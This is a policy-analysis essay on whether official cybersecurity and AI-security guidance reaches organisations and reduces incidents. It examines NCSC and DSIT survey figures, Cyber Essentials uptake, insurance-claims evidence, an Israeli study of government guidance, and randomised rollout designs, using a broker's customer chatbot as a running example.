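Official guidance rarely identifies which precaution matters most, which an IT manager with one free day needs to know. The 2023 guidelines and the UK's code of practice follow the stages of a system's life, beginning with design. That order suits a company about to build a system, but the broker's chatbot is already answering customers. The European standard based on the British code contains 72 actions. The October guidance has only ten practices, but the first alone contains ten separate recommendations.

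Readers may also struggle to tell which documents are for them. The October guidance is primarily for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. But four days later, an NSA press release strongly encouraged "all organizations utilizing" the technology to adopt the practices. A small firm using a model that anyone can download would, if it took this literally, spend time preventing unauthorised copying of the model's weights.

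Other documents are not meant to give instructions. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, describes its work on AI incident response as an outline of why preparation is necessary and what to consider, and states that it is not a list of best practices. This may suit senior managers and policymakers, who are among its intended readers, but it would not be much use to someone handling an incident in progress, such as a chatbot sending out customer records.

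Experts seem to recognise that finding and applying advice is a problem. Those consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a library of trusted tools and advice first for cost-effectiveness and ready-made incident response plans third. Gekker and colleagues also point out that cost or a lack of staff can prevent organisations from using a fix even where one exists. A library would save the broker's manager some searching, but if it held a dozen guides and did not rank their recommendations, the manager would still have to choose among hundreds of recommendations.

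The May 2026 guidance on agents sets one general priority, which is to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The AI company TinyFish picked this out as the main instruction. Managers can use it to decide what to do when safety conflicts with convenience, but not to choose which safeguard to set up first. The NCSC's December advice on AI-enabled attacks is much easier to act on. KBY Technologies was able to reduce it to two steps, exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing updates within hours.

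The list for the broker's chatbot could be similarly short. Allowing it to open only the logged-in customer's record should come first, because this limits the damage whatever the cause. A daily limit on refunds, with a person approving anything above it, should come next. Filtering letters for suspicious wording can wait. A cyber centre could put this list on a single page and refer companies that build their own models to the longer guides.

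## Whether organisations follow the advice

A one-page list would protect the broker only if somebody at the firm read it and changed the chatbot's settings. A cyber centre can easily count the guides and alerts it sends out, but it is much harder to find out what people do with them. Most of the figures below come from the UK and concern cybersecurity in general, and only a few are about AI.

### What the NCSC reports about itself

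TNW's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) gives the main figures from the NCSC's annual review for the year to August 2026. The centre's incident team received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks. It judged that 337 needed its support and rated 80 as nationally significant. The NCSC's free Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to signs that someone might have broken into their systems.

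The numbers of alerts and supported cases measure output, so they do not show whether organisations acted on the alerts. The centre could measure uptake by checking how many of the 8,500 in the Early Warning count still showed the same signs a month later.

The number of nationally significant incidents looks more like an outcome measure. It fell by 61%, from the 204 that Infosecurity Magazine gave for the previous year to 80, although the number of reports rose by 6%. The fall could reflect better security, but it could also reflect luck, a change in attackers' targets or a change in how the centre rates incidents. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI took the rise in serious incidents in 2025 as a sign that defences were falling behind. By the same reasoning, the fall in 2026 would mean that they had pulled well ahead. The NCSC clearly doesn't believe this, since it says in the same review that an AI-powered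 ransomware attack on critical infrastructure is highly likely by 2028.

In the review, 88% of incidents at large organisations started through a flaw in a system open to the internet, a phishing message, a misused account or a remote access service. Ordinary official advice covers all four, so many of the victims had probably not followed it fully. This evidence is indirect, because a careful firm can also fall for a phishing message, and the review has no count of firms that avoided incidents by following the advice.

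The review's figures are also little help in judging which of the centre's activities are worth the money. RUSI noted in 2025 that the NCSC was investing in research on which interventions work, which should be more useful than publishing totals for another year.

### Who has heard of the advice

The UK government funds an annual survey on cybersecurity, and the latest results are in DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). Between August and December 2025, the research company Ipsos surveyed random samples of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, mostly by telephone, and then interviewed 44 organisations in depth. The margin of error for businesses is at most 2.6 percentage points, or 3.8 for questions that only half of them answered. The statistics regulator, OSR, reviewed the survey for the first time this year and judged in its *Compliance review of statistics from the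 Cyber Security Breaches Survey* that the government presents the results impartially.

The sample excludes sole traders, but 81% of the remaining UK businesses have fewer than ten employees. DSIT weights the results to match, so a figure for "businesses" mostly describes very small firms.

Few businesses think of the government when they want cybersecurity advice. In the previous year, 44% had looked for outside information. When interviewers asked where they got it, 27% of businesses mentioned a consultant or IT provider, 4% mentioned any government or public source, and 1% named the NCSC.

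People often forget where they heard something, so the interviewers also read out the names of official schemes. This produced much higher figures. Some 30% of businesses had heard of Cyber Aware, a publicity campaign. For the Cyber Essentials certificate the figure was 17%, and the same share had heard of the *10 Steps to Cyber Security* guidance.

Prompting can instead overstate awareness, because people may claim to recognise a name that sounds plausible. In the same survey, 22% of businesses said they had heard of the Software Security Code of Practice, which the government had launched only in May 2025 for companies that develop or sell software. It seems unlikely that more businesses really knew of it than of Cyber Essentials, or that it had reached 21% of firms with fewer than ten employees.

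A firm can also benefit from the NCSC's guidance without knowing it exists, if its IT contractor follows it. The survey would not capture this benefit. About half of businesses (48%) use an outside cybersecurity provider, as do 64% of those with 10 to 49 employees. A centre with limited staff might therefore achieve more by persuading IT contractors than by trying to reach more than a million small firms directly.

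### From knowing to doing

When prompted, 58% of businesses recalled at least one piece of government guidance or publicity. Of these, 38% (about 22% of all businesses) said they had changed something as a result, and 46% (about 27% of all businesses) said they had done nothing.

A year earlier only 38% had recalled any official advice, so awareness seems to have risen sharply. Part of the rise may come from the two new codes of practice that DSIT added to the list. Among businesses that were aware, the share that did nothing also rose, from 39% to 46%. The newly aware businesses may have been less interested in the advice, or may only have recognised a name.

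A firm that already does what the advice recommends can reasonably do nothing in response. Cyber Essentials requires controls in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, access rights, protection from malware, and software updates. In the survey, 24% of businesses reported controls in all five, but only 17% had heard of the scheme, so some must have adopted the controls for other reasons, perhaps because their contractor or software set them up. This is good for security, but a centre that took credit for the whole 24% would overstate its influence. Five years earlier, the share with all five was higher, at 29%.

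Larger businesses do much more, as these results show.

| Share of businesses that | 1–9 employees | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| have heard of Cyber Essentials | 14% | 25% | 56% | 64% | 17% |
| have a formal cybersecurity policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% | 36% |
| trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% | 19% |
| review the risks from their direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% | 15% |

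The last row is especially relevant to AI, because organisations following the joint guidance should question whoever supplies their models and data. Fewer than half of even the largest businesses formally review the cybersecurity risks from their direct suppliers.

Firms can also stop following advice. Among businesses with 10 to 49 employees, the share that had carried out a cybersecurity risk assessment fell from 48% to 41% in a year, and the share with a continuity plan covering cyber incidents fell from 53% to 44%. Both had risen the year before. The smallest businesses improved in some ways. For example, the share that required a second proof of identity at login rose from 35% to 43%. It may therefore be premature for a centre to announce success after one good year.

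### What firms say and what they do

In the survey, 72% of businesses said that cybersecurity was a high priority for their senior managers. A manager at one small firm, however, said of its leaders that "they just want to tell clients we are secure". Only 30% of businesses had assessed their cyber risks in the past year, and 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. Nearly all (94%) had acted in at least one of the areas covered by the *10 Steps*, but only 41% had acted in five or more and 3% in all ten, which the government doesn't expect of every firm.

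These answers may be too favourable. In the survey's technical report, DSIT warns that organisations may give answers that make them look good, and that those that have had serious incidents may be less willing to take part. Ipsos promises respondents anonymity to reduce this problem. DSIT says it has no direct evidence that the problem leads the survey to undercount incidents.

The government's count of Cyber Essentials certificates allows a rough check on the survey. In the survey, 5% of businesses said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, which would be about 71,000 of the roughly 1.4 million businesses implied by DSIT's estimates. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the number of certificates rose by 20% to 61,430 in the year to June 2026. The total for the year before the survey was therefore about 51,000, which includes charities and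 organisations with certificates at both levels. Sampling error could explain some of the gap, and a firm might say it "adheres" to the standard without having paid for a certificate. But the gap is in the direction expected from DSIT's warning.

Certificates are better evidence than survey answers, though most still rely on what firms say. Of the 61,430 certificates, 46,245 were at the basic level, where an organisation assesses itself, and 15,185 were at the Plus level, which requires an outside audit. Nearly three-quarters of the basic certificates were renewals, so perhaps 12,000 or 13,000 went to organisations new to the scheme.

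The total is at most about 4% of the 1.4 million businesses in the survey's population. Muncaster compares it with the UK's 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses, which would put coverage at about 1%, but that seems too harsh because the 5.7 million presumably include many people who work alone. Both figures are low for a scheme that covers only the basics, and a certificate would not show whether the broker had restricted its chatbot's access to customer records.

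DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) gives the newest figure, reporting that over 140 firms have signed the Cyber Resilience Pledge, which the government formally launched in July. Signatories promise to make cybersecurity a board responsibility, join Early Warning, and require Cyber Essentials across their supply chains. The number of signatures does not show whether firms keep these promises or how many suppliers they affect. A single supermarket chain could have thousands of suppliers, so the supply-chain promise could affect far more firms than have signed.

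It is unclear how much pressure from customers leads organisations to seek Cyber Essentials certification. Muncaster reports a government finding that none of the organisations that sought a certificate in the past year did so because a customer had asked. This is hard to believe when tens of thousands of organisations sought one, and it seems inconsistent with the interviews for the Breaches Survey, in which a small technology firm said it was looking into the scheme "purely because clients are asking for it". The share of large businesses that require their suppliers to have Cyber Essentials also rose from 10% to 26% in a year, although the survey included only 155 large businesses.

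### Security practices for AI

The 2025/2026 survey was the first in the series with a section on firms' use of AI. It showed that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were in the process of doing so and 6% were actively considering it. Of the businesses in these three groups, 24% had cybersecurity practices or processes to manage the risks of AI. Another 38% planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31% had no plans to.

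The 24% figure understates the share of AI users with such practices, because a firm that is only considering AI may not need them yet. But businesses with these practices make up only about 7% of all businesses (24% of 31%). Even if all of them were already using AI, they would be about 35% of the businesses using it, and roughly two-thirds would still have no security practices for it.

The figure also gives little detail about what the practices were. A firm could answer yes because it had told staff not to paste customers' details into a public chatbot, which is sensible but would not protect against hidden instructions in a claim letter. Firms with good practices may also have got them from a software supplier without reading any official guidance.

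The survey's published results contain no figure for awareness or use of the government's AI code of practice, although DSIT asked about two general codes published later, in April and May 2025. Nor do the results cover the joint guidance on AI from the NCSC and its foreign partners, or the European standard based on the AI code. It would be easy to ask whether firms had heard of the code, but more useful to ask about a specific precaution, such as whether a firm's chatbot can open the records of customers other than the one it is talking to.

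In September 2026, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, published a more recent survey on preparations for AI incidents. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the survey covered more than 1,800 security professionals worldwide and that 64% of their organisations had never rehearsed an AI incident. Only 8% did so regularly, while 17% included AI incidents in broader exercises. Nearly half (48%) had no written plan for an AI incident or didn't know whether they had one. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the share without exercises as 71%, which may be the figure for Europe.

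ISACA's respondents work at organisations that employ security professionals. The typical British business employs none, so these organisations are probably better prepared, which makes the 64% more worrying. However, the survey took place before the American agencies published their detailed advice on AI incidents in October. Official guidance had recommended preparing for incidents since 2023, but ISACA measured what organisations did, not whether they were following advice.

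### Why firms that know the advice do not act

Interviews for the Breaches Survey suggest several reasons. Some small businesses thought that official guidance was written for bigger organisations with more complicated systems, and could not apply it to their own. They wanted simple, step-by-step guides. The owner of one very small firm had asked grandchildren for advice but found their explanations too technical. Others warned that the government might be sending out too much information, and some were not sure whether messages claiming to come from the government were genuine.

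Clearer writing could help these firms, but it would not have helped a health and social care business that could not afford £18,000 for new computers, or a manufacturer whose machines depend on software too old to meet the Cyber Essentials requirements. These two businesses need money, equipment or somebody to do the work, as supporters of hands-on services argue.

A medium-sized wholesale or retail business, by contrast, adopted a new customer database even though a member of staff had pointed out that it did not support a second login check. The firm knew this before the purchase and could presumably have chosen another product, so this case best fits the argument for binding requirements. The interviews were too few to show how common each problem is, but a centre could ask about them in a larger survey before deciding whether to spend its money on shorter guides or on engineers.

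Commercial pressure sometimes gets unconvinced organisations to act. One charity in the education sector had never found the Cyber Essentials standard very useful, but was considering the Plus certificate because insurers had begun to ask for it. Another said that without at least the basic certificate, insurance would be "prohibitively expensive". Both would count as successes in the uptake figures, although insurance was their reason for complying.

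### Orders compared with advice

Heavily regulated industries in Britain do better than others, as would be expected if legal duties improve uptake. In the Breaches Survey, 54% of finance and insurance businesses had a board member responsible for cybersecurity, compared with 31% of all businesses and 20% in retail and wholesale. Interviewees in regulated fields such as healthcare also tended to check their suppliers more formally. But a bank has more money to lose than a shop and can afford more security staff, so it would probably take more precautions even without a regulator.

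CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws allows a closer comparison, because federal agencies must fix the flaws it lists, while private companies are only advised to. Even if agencies are missing their deadlines, as Jacob Krell says, they could still be fixing the flaws sooner than they would without an order.

A researcher could test whether the order speeds up repairs by comparing how long agencies and companies take, on average, to fix both listed and unlisted flaws. Suppose agencies took 20 days to fix a listed flaw and companies took 50. The 30-day difference might be due to the order, or agencies might have better security teams. If agencies took 60 days to fix unlisted flaws and companies took 70, agencies would be ten days faster even without a deadline. The order might then explain the remaining 20 days.

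Even this estimate could be too high. Engineers who rush to meet a deadline may put off other repairs, so agencies would take longer to fix unlisted flaws. If agencies took 60 days to fix those flaws but would have taken 50 without the order, their usual advantage over companies would be 20 days, and the order's effect would be only ten days. The delay would also leave agencies exposed to the unlisted flaws for longer, though this may be worthwhile if attackers are much more likely to use the listed ones.

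The comparison would not show whether the catalogue is useful as advice, because companies can read it too. To find that out, the researcher would have to check whether companies fix a flaw faster after CISA lists it. But CISA adds a flaw once it knows that attackers are using it, and companies may hear about the attacks from their suppliers or the news at about the same time.

Results from federal agencies might also not apply to a small business like the broker, which has far fewer IT staff. The catalogue lists flaws that an update or another specific repair can fix, so it is a poor guide to how a deadline would work for prompt injection.

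## Whether following the advice reduces incidents

A firm can fully follow official advice and still have as many security incidents as before. No study seems to have measured whether guidance on AI security reduces incidents. The nearest evidence comes from general cybersecurity, mainly the UK's Cyber Essentials certificate and insurers' records of which customers make claims.

### What a guide could achieve

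The number of incidents that advice prevents in a year is roughly the product of four quantities:

incidents avoided = baseline incidents × share of firms that comply × share of incidents with causes the advice covers × share of those incidents that it blocks

Suppose 10,000 firms have chatbots and, without any advice, 2% of them (200) would have a security incident each year. A cyber centre publishes a guide, and 15% of the firms follow it. The guide covers the causes of half the incidents, and firms that follow it prevent 60% of those. The guide therefore prevents 200 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 9 incidents a year, or 4.5% of the total.

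Among the 1,500 firms that follow the guide, incidents fall from 30 to 21. But the national total falls only from 200 to 191, which could easily happen by chance. Under the formula, persuading another 15% of firms to follow the guide would prevent nine more incidents, while improving the advice until it blocked every attack it covers would prevent only six more. The centre may therefore do better to put its effort into persuading more firms.

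The calculation assumes that firms that follow the guide would otherwise have had an average number of incidents. If they were already careful and had half the average risk, the guide would prevent only four or five incidents. The calculation also leaves out attackers who fail at one firm and move on to the next, which would reduce the benefit, and firms that become safer because their suppliers followed the guide, which would increase it.

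### How many attacks Cyber Essentials would stop

Researchers have tried to estimate the last two terms for the five controls in Cyber Essentials, which include firewalls and software updates. The best-known attempt is *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*, in which Such, Vidler and colleagues (2015) picked 200 software flaws at random from public lists for 2013 and 2014. They interviewed four small companies, modelled their networks on paper and, without attacking any real systems, judged whether the controls would deal with each flaw.

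The controls dealt fully with 131 of the 200 flaws, partly with 61, and not at all with eight. In 59 of the 61 partial cases, a firm would have stayed exposed until the software's maker released an update. Only 137 of the flaws applied to at least one of the four companies. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a later article by Such, Ciholas and colleagues on the same work, reports that the controls dealt fully with 95 of these, partly with 40, and not at all with two.

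The UK government has made the result sound better than it was. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) states that the controls mitigated 99% of the 200 flaws, and that none were mitigated without them. The 99% includes flaws that were only partly mitigated, and it applies only to the four companies' networks. Across the full list, the controls fully mitigated about 66%. The claim that no flaws were mitigated without the controls is nearly true by definition, because the comparison network had none of them, whereas almost any real firm has a firewall or some antivirus software.

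Attackers also don't choose flaws at random, and often they don't need one, because they can trick an employee into giving away a password. Such and colleagues left out phishing, insiders and targeted attacks, and assumed that firms would apply the controls almost perfectly. Their work is decent evidence that the five controls suit one common type of attack, but it does not show that a certified firm would avoid 99% of attacks.

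In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) used 50 reports of real breaches from a security company, 45 of which had enough detail to analyse. For each of the 45, they drew a tree of the events that led to the breach and marked the points where a control would have interrupted it. A second researcher reviewed every tree. They found that the Cyber Essentials controls alone would have been enough in 17 of the 45 cases when they considered the whole first phase of the attack, and in 25 when they considered only the earliest steps of that phase. Most of the other cases needed additional controls, such as staff training or monitoring.

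These results put the product of the formula's last two terms between 38% and 56%, compared with 30% in the example of the 10,000 firms. With those figures the guide would prevent 11 to 17 incidents instead of nine. But the researchers knew how each attack had unfolded, which makes it easier to see where a control belonged, and they assumed that the control would have worked. Both probably make the estimate too high. The sample probably also pulls it down, because it leaves out attacks that a firm's controls stopped completely, which would have given the security company no breach to report.

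For AI systems, this evidence is mostly about the servers and accounts around the model. None of the five controls would stop a chatbot from following instructions hidden in a claim letter.

### The insurance claims of certified firms

In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, an October 2024 speech published by the UK government, Feryal Clark, then the cybersecurity minister, said insurance data showed that organisations certified under the scheme were 92% less likely to make a claim, and that the government could "now prove" the scheme improved security. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* noted that attacks were at record highs and that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had a certificate. These findings are compatible with the minister's claim, because if 1% of firms comply, even advice that prevents 92% of their incidents will reduce the national total by less than 1%.

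The official evaluation came out on the same day as the speech and gives an older figure from the NCSC. In 2022, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. Comparing customers with the same policy rules out differences in what the insurance covers, but not differences between the customers.

Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of an incident each year and careless firms have a 6% chance, whether or not they have a certificate. Careful firms are more likely to apply for one, so 80% of certified firms are careful, compared with 20% of the others. The incident rates are then:

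- certified firms: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%
- uncertified firms: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6% = 5%

Certified firms have 60% fewer incidents, but certification caused none of the difference. This is a selection effect, and a minister who saw only the incident totals for certified and uncertified firms could easily conclude that the scheme works.

However, with the same mix of careful and careless firms, selection alone could not produce a gap of more than 75%, even if careful firms had no incidents. With any mix, it could produce a 92% gap only if careless firms were at least 12.5 times as likely as careful ones to have an incident. So if the insurance figures are sound, and certified and uncertified firms do not differ greatly in something else such as size, the certificate or its controls probably helped.

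The benefit could still be much smaller than the headline figure. If the controls halved the risk for every certified firm in the example, the certified rate would fall from 2% to 1%. That rate would be 80% lower than the rate for uncertified firms, but the controls would have reduced certified firms' risk by only 50%.

How firms got their insurance may also affect the comparison. Certification includes cyber insurance at no extra cost. If the comparison included firms insured this way, some may have forgotten they were covered and never claimed, whereas a firm that bought the same policy itself may have done so because it expected an incident. A percentage is also hard to interpret without the number of claims behind it, because five claims against 25 and 500 against 2,500 both give an 80% gap.

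A certified firm may not have all the controls. Cooper (2023) reviewed the scheme's questions and tests, interviewed a former assessor, and concluded in *Mind the security gap* that neither level of certificate could serve as an independent measure of assurance. If some certified firms lack the controls, comparing certified and uncertified firms will understate what the controls can do, though it may still be a fair test of the scheme as it operates in practice.

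### What the official evaluation measured

Pye Tait Consulting, which carried out the 2024 evaluation for DSIT, did not try to measure the number of attacks because it judged that they were too infrequent and that firms were too reluctant to disclose them. It used "other measures" instead, mostly opinions. Between October and December 2023 it surveyed 606 organisations that had or used to have a certificate, and 516 that had never had one.

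Among users of the scheme, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection, and 91% felt more confident of being protected if an attack came. But organisations that had never had a certificate reported similarly high understanding and confidence. The evaluation attributes this to overconfidence among the uncertified, which may be right, but people who had paid for a certificate could have been overconfident too. Users also thought they would very likely have put the controls in place without the scheme. If so, the certificate itself might have prevented few incidents, even if the controls prevented many.

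Clark also said in her speech that the government knew organisations that required certificates from their suppliers had fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the evaluation, only 8% of users had noticed such a reduction, while 57% found it too difficult to tell. She may have had other data, but the evaluation gives her claim little support.

The survey sample was not random, because certification bodies passed on the link to users, and the evaluators could not match certified organisations in detail with uncertified ones. They had considered surveying organisations before certification and again at least a year later, but chose to compare two groups instead, partly because it was quicker. The scheme had already been running for nine years, so the government had had plenty of time to start a slower study.

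### What insurers have learned from claims

Insurers have a financial reason to find out which precautions work, and they have records of losses. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviewed 18 studies that linked security measures to incidents or claims at real organisations. Eleven came from industry and seven from universities, and none was a randomised trial. Both its authors have ties to Coalition, an insurer whose data they used.

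Reducing the number of ways into a network, for instance by switching off unused features, and installing updates quickly both performed consistently well. In a 2023 study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, organisations that used such "hardening techniques" were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. Coalition found that customers using software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to claim.

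The results conflict for a second login check. Microsoft found that it reduced the risk of an account being compromised by 99%, but it had the weakest link to claims among the 11 controls tested in the Marsh study. The review suggests that organisations apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh's large clients face more skilled attackers. Both explanations are plausible, but the first would call for better installation and the second for stronger kinds of login check.

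Among ransomware victims, 69% of organisations with a second login check paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without one. This comparison is also misleading, because the check does not help a firm recover its files. Organisations that had it were probably better run in general and so had better ways to recover, which is the same selection effect.

Selection can also make good precautions look useless. Banks, for example, invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because they have a lot of money to steal. *SoK*, an earlier review of cyber risk research by Woods and Böhme, warns that simple statistical comparisons give spurious results for reasons like this.

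Selection is also a problem for Marsh McLennan's method, which matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims and scored each control by the correlation. The update, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), found that organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Rehearsals mainly help after an attack has succeeded, so it is not obvious why they would prevent one. Marsh suggests that planning encourages other good habits, but it is at least as likely that firms with good habits choose to hold rehearsals. A 13% difference is small enough for selection to explain all of it, unlike the 80% and 92% figures for Cyber Essentials.

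Other recent figures have similar weaknesses. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that the severity of claims fell by more than half and large claims by around 30%, and credits big companies' spending on security. Without a comparison group, the fall could equally be due to a change in what criminals were doing. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) compared incidents before and after organisations changed their controls on recorded dates. This is better evidence because it establishes that the precautions came first. Incidents at four financial organisations fell by only 4% to 9%, and the study attributes the small size of the fall to their stronger defences at the start. But organisations often improve their security after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

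*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) uses insurers' results to argue that insurance itself can improve security, which most scholars doubt. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurers, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) averaged 29% below the market. The paper argues that pricing alone cannot explain this, and that the better insurers' security requirements and advice must have helped. However, part of the gap is automatic because the group was selected for its low ratios. The paper also credits these insurers with choosing their customers well, but turning away careless firms reduces an insurer's claims without making those firms safer.

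The 2024 review concluded that how well a firm applies a control matters more than whether it has one, so laws that require particular controls are unlikely to reduce risk much. It argued instead for public support for processes such as updating, and cited CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws as a successful example. This favours the clearinghouses over a binding checklist, but the evidence supports only part of the argument. Firms that update quickly do make fewer insurance claims, but the review's studies did not test whether the catalogue made anyone update faster.

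### A test of official guidance in Israel

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether government guidance works. Israel's National Cyber Directorate issued more than 140 pages of guidance in June 2017 and later commissioned a compulsory survey of businesses, which ran from 2020 to 2021. The paper analyses the 993 firms that knew about the guidance. Of the 384 that said they had fully implemented it, 42% had dealt with an attack, successful or not, in the past year, compared with 49% of the others.

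The researchers also looked at how many of 20 precautions each firm used. In a simple analysis, each extra precaution was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident. Firms often add precautions after an attack, and firms that expect to be targets buy more of them, so the precautions themselves are presumably not causing the incidents.

To get around this, the researchers used instrumental variables. This method requires a factor that affects incidents only by changing how many precautions a firm takes, and they chose full implementation of the guidance. After adjusting for size, industry and use of the internet, firms that had fully implemented it used about 1.2 more precautions than the others, and their chance of an incident was nearly six percentage points lower. If the extra precautions caused the whole difference, each one reduced the risk by about five points.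 Using the same method, the researchers estimated that adopting six basic precautions would cut the risk for the most exposed large firms from 80% to 42%.

That estimate is very uncertain, as its standard error implies a 95% range from a fall of 81 points to a rise of five. Gandal and colleagues also treat implementing the guidance as a sign of vigilance, and assume that vigilance prevents incidents only by leading firms to take more precautions. But a vigilant firm probably also sets up each precaution more carefully and is more suspicious of odd emails. If so, the method overstates the precautions' effect by including the effect of the firm's general carefulness. The researchers note, however, that some firms may have implemented the guidance only after an attack, which would make the precautions look less effective than they were.

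The study is reasonable evidence that basic precautions help. It is weaker evidence that the guidance itself helps, because the firms that followed it chose to do so and may have taken the precautions anyway.

### How many firms a study needs

Serious incidents are rare enough that even a well-designed study can miss a real effect. To compare the share of firms with an incident in two equal groups, a researcher can estimate the number of firms needed in each group as follows:

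n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the incident rates in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the study would have a 5% chance of finding a difference if the advice did nothing. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size.

If advice cuts the incident rate from 2% to 1%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 firms per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, detecting a smaller effect requires a much larger study.

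| Fall in the yearly incident rate | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| From 2% to 1.4% | 7,300 |
| From 2% to 1.8% | 73,000 |
| From 2% to 1.91% | 370,000 |

The second and fourth rows are for the guide that prevented nine incidents. It cut the rate from 2% to 1.4% among firms that followed it, and from 2% to 1.91% among all firms. A researcher could detect its effect by comparing 7,300 firms that followed it with 7,300 that didn't, but that comparison would have selection bias. Comparing a whole country that had the guide with one that didn't would avoid selection between firms, but would require 370,000 firms in each country. The countries would also differ in other ways.

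Existing data are far too limited to show reliably whether following the advice reduces incidents. Only about 5% of the businesses in the UK's latest Breaches Survey, or roughly 100, said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, which is too few to reliably detect even a fall in risk from 2% to 1%. Insurers have many more customers, but claims are rarer than incidents. The 2024 review cites one insurer, At-Bay, with a claims frequency of 0.12%. At that rate, detecting a halving would take about 39,000 customers in each group.

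A study that finds no significant effect may just have been too small to detect one, so its result does not prove that a cyber centre's advice failed.

### Herley's argument about necessary measures

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no study, however large, can test some security advice. His premise is that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because an attack nobody has tried yet might work.

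Suppose an adviser tells the broker that filtering claim letters is *sufficient* to make its chatbot secure. One malicious letter that gets through will refute this. But if the adviser says that filtering is *necessary*, the broker can refute this only by producing a chatbot that is secure without a filter, and it can't show that any chatbot is secure. Even if an unfiltered chatbot ran for ten years without an incident, the adviser could reply that it had been lucky.

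Herley argues that lists of necessary measures can therefore only get longer, because a new attack is a reason to add a measure but no possible observation could justify removing one. He adds that there is no systematic way to decide which measures matter most.

Experts used to tell people to choose a strong random password for every account and never to reuse one, an example Herley gave in a lecture on his paper *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). In the paper, he calculated that someone with 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,524 random bits, equivalent to 1,361 digits of pi. Almost nobody could do this, but each rule seemed necessary, so there was no obvious point at which experts had to give one up.

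The history of Cyber Essentials partly fits his argument. The 2015 study suggested that the five controls were nearly sufficient against one type of attack. Badva and colleagues examined real breaches and found many that required more than those five to prevent, so they raised the possibility of adding backups, monitoring and other controls to the scheme. They did not propose dropping any of the five, although software updates were relevant in only 19 of their 45 cases. The UK's AI code similarly grew from 12 principles to 13 after consultation. But the government cut back the code's testing provisions because respondents found them too prescriptive, which suggests that practical objections can shorten a list even when no observation could.

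Herley's argument does not apply to a claim about rates, such as "this control halves insurance claims", because a large enough comparison can show such a claim to be false. If the Marsh study had accounted for selection, it could have given insurers a reason to rank a second login check below updates. Cyber centres could therefore avoid much of the problem by saying how much a measure is likely to help, and against what, instead of saying that a firm must have it.

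Defenders of a useless measure can still respond to each study by claiming a smaller benefit. If a study rules out a 50% reduction in incidents, they can say the measure achieves 10%, and testing that takes 73,000 firms per group. Deciding beforehand how large a benefit would justify the cost avoids this problem. If a filter costs the broker £2,000 a year and a typical incident costs £100,000, the filter has to reduce the yearly risk by two percentage points to pay for itself. A broker with a 2% yearly risk can reject it without a study, because even a perfect filter would only break even.

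### Designs that could work

A centre that can't help every firm at once can test whether its help works by choosing at random which firms get it first. Suppose 12,000 firms want an engineer to check their chatbots and the centre can help 4,000 a year. It could draw lots to decide which firms get help in the first, second and third years. If 1.2% of the helped firms have an incident in the first year, compared with 2% of those still waiting, the help probably caused the difference, since careful firms were no more likely to win the draw and a sudden increase in attacks would affect both groups. If the second group's rate also fell once it received help, the evidence would be stronger.

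Researchers call this a staggered rollout. It would suit the pilots already described, including the Center for Internet Security's work with local governments, but not a published guide, because firms on the waiting list could read it too. The engineers might find incidents that firms would otherwise have missed, which would make the helped group look worse, so the centre should look for incidents in the same way in both groups.

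Where help is voluntary, the centre could randomise the offer. Suppose it offers a free security check to 32,000 firms chosen at random and compares them with another 32,000. In the first group, 40% accept, while 10% of the second group arrange a similar check themselves. The incident rate is 1.7% in the first group and 2% in the second. The offer therefore caused an extra 30% of firms to have a check and reduced the overall incident rate by 0.3 percentage points. For those extra firms, the check reduced the risk by 0.3 ÷ 0.3, or one percentage point.

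The researcher has to compare all the firms that received the offer with all those that did not. Comparing only the firms that accepted would bring back the selection effect, because careful firms are more likely to accept. The calculation is the same kind that Gandal and colleagues used, but with a random draw in place of vigilance. The random draw is much more convincing because it can't be connected with how careful a firm is.

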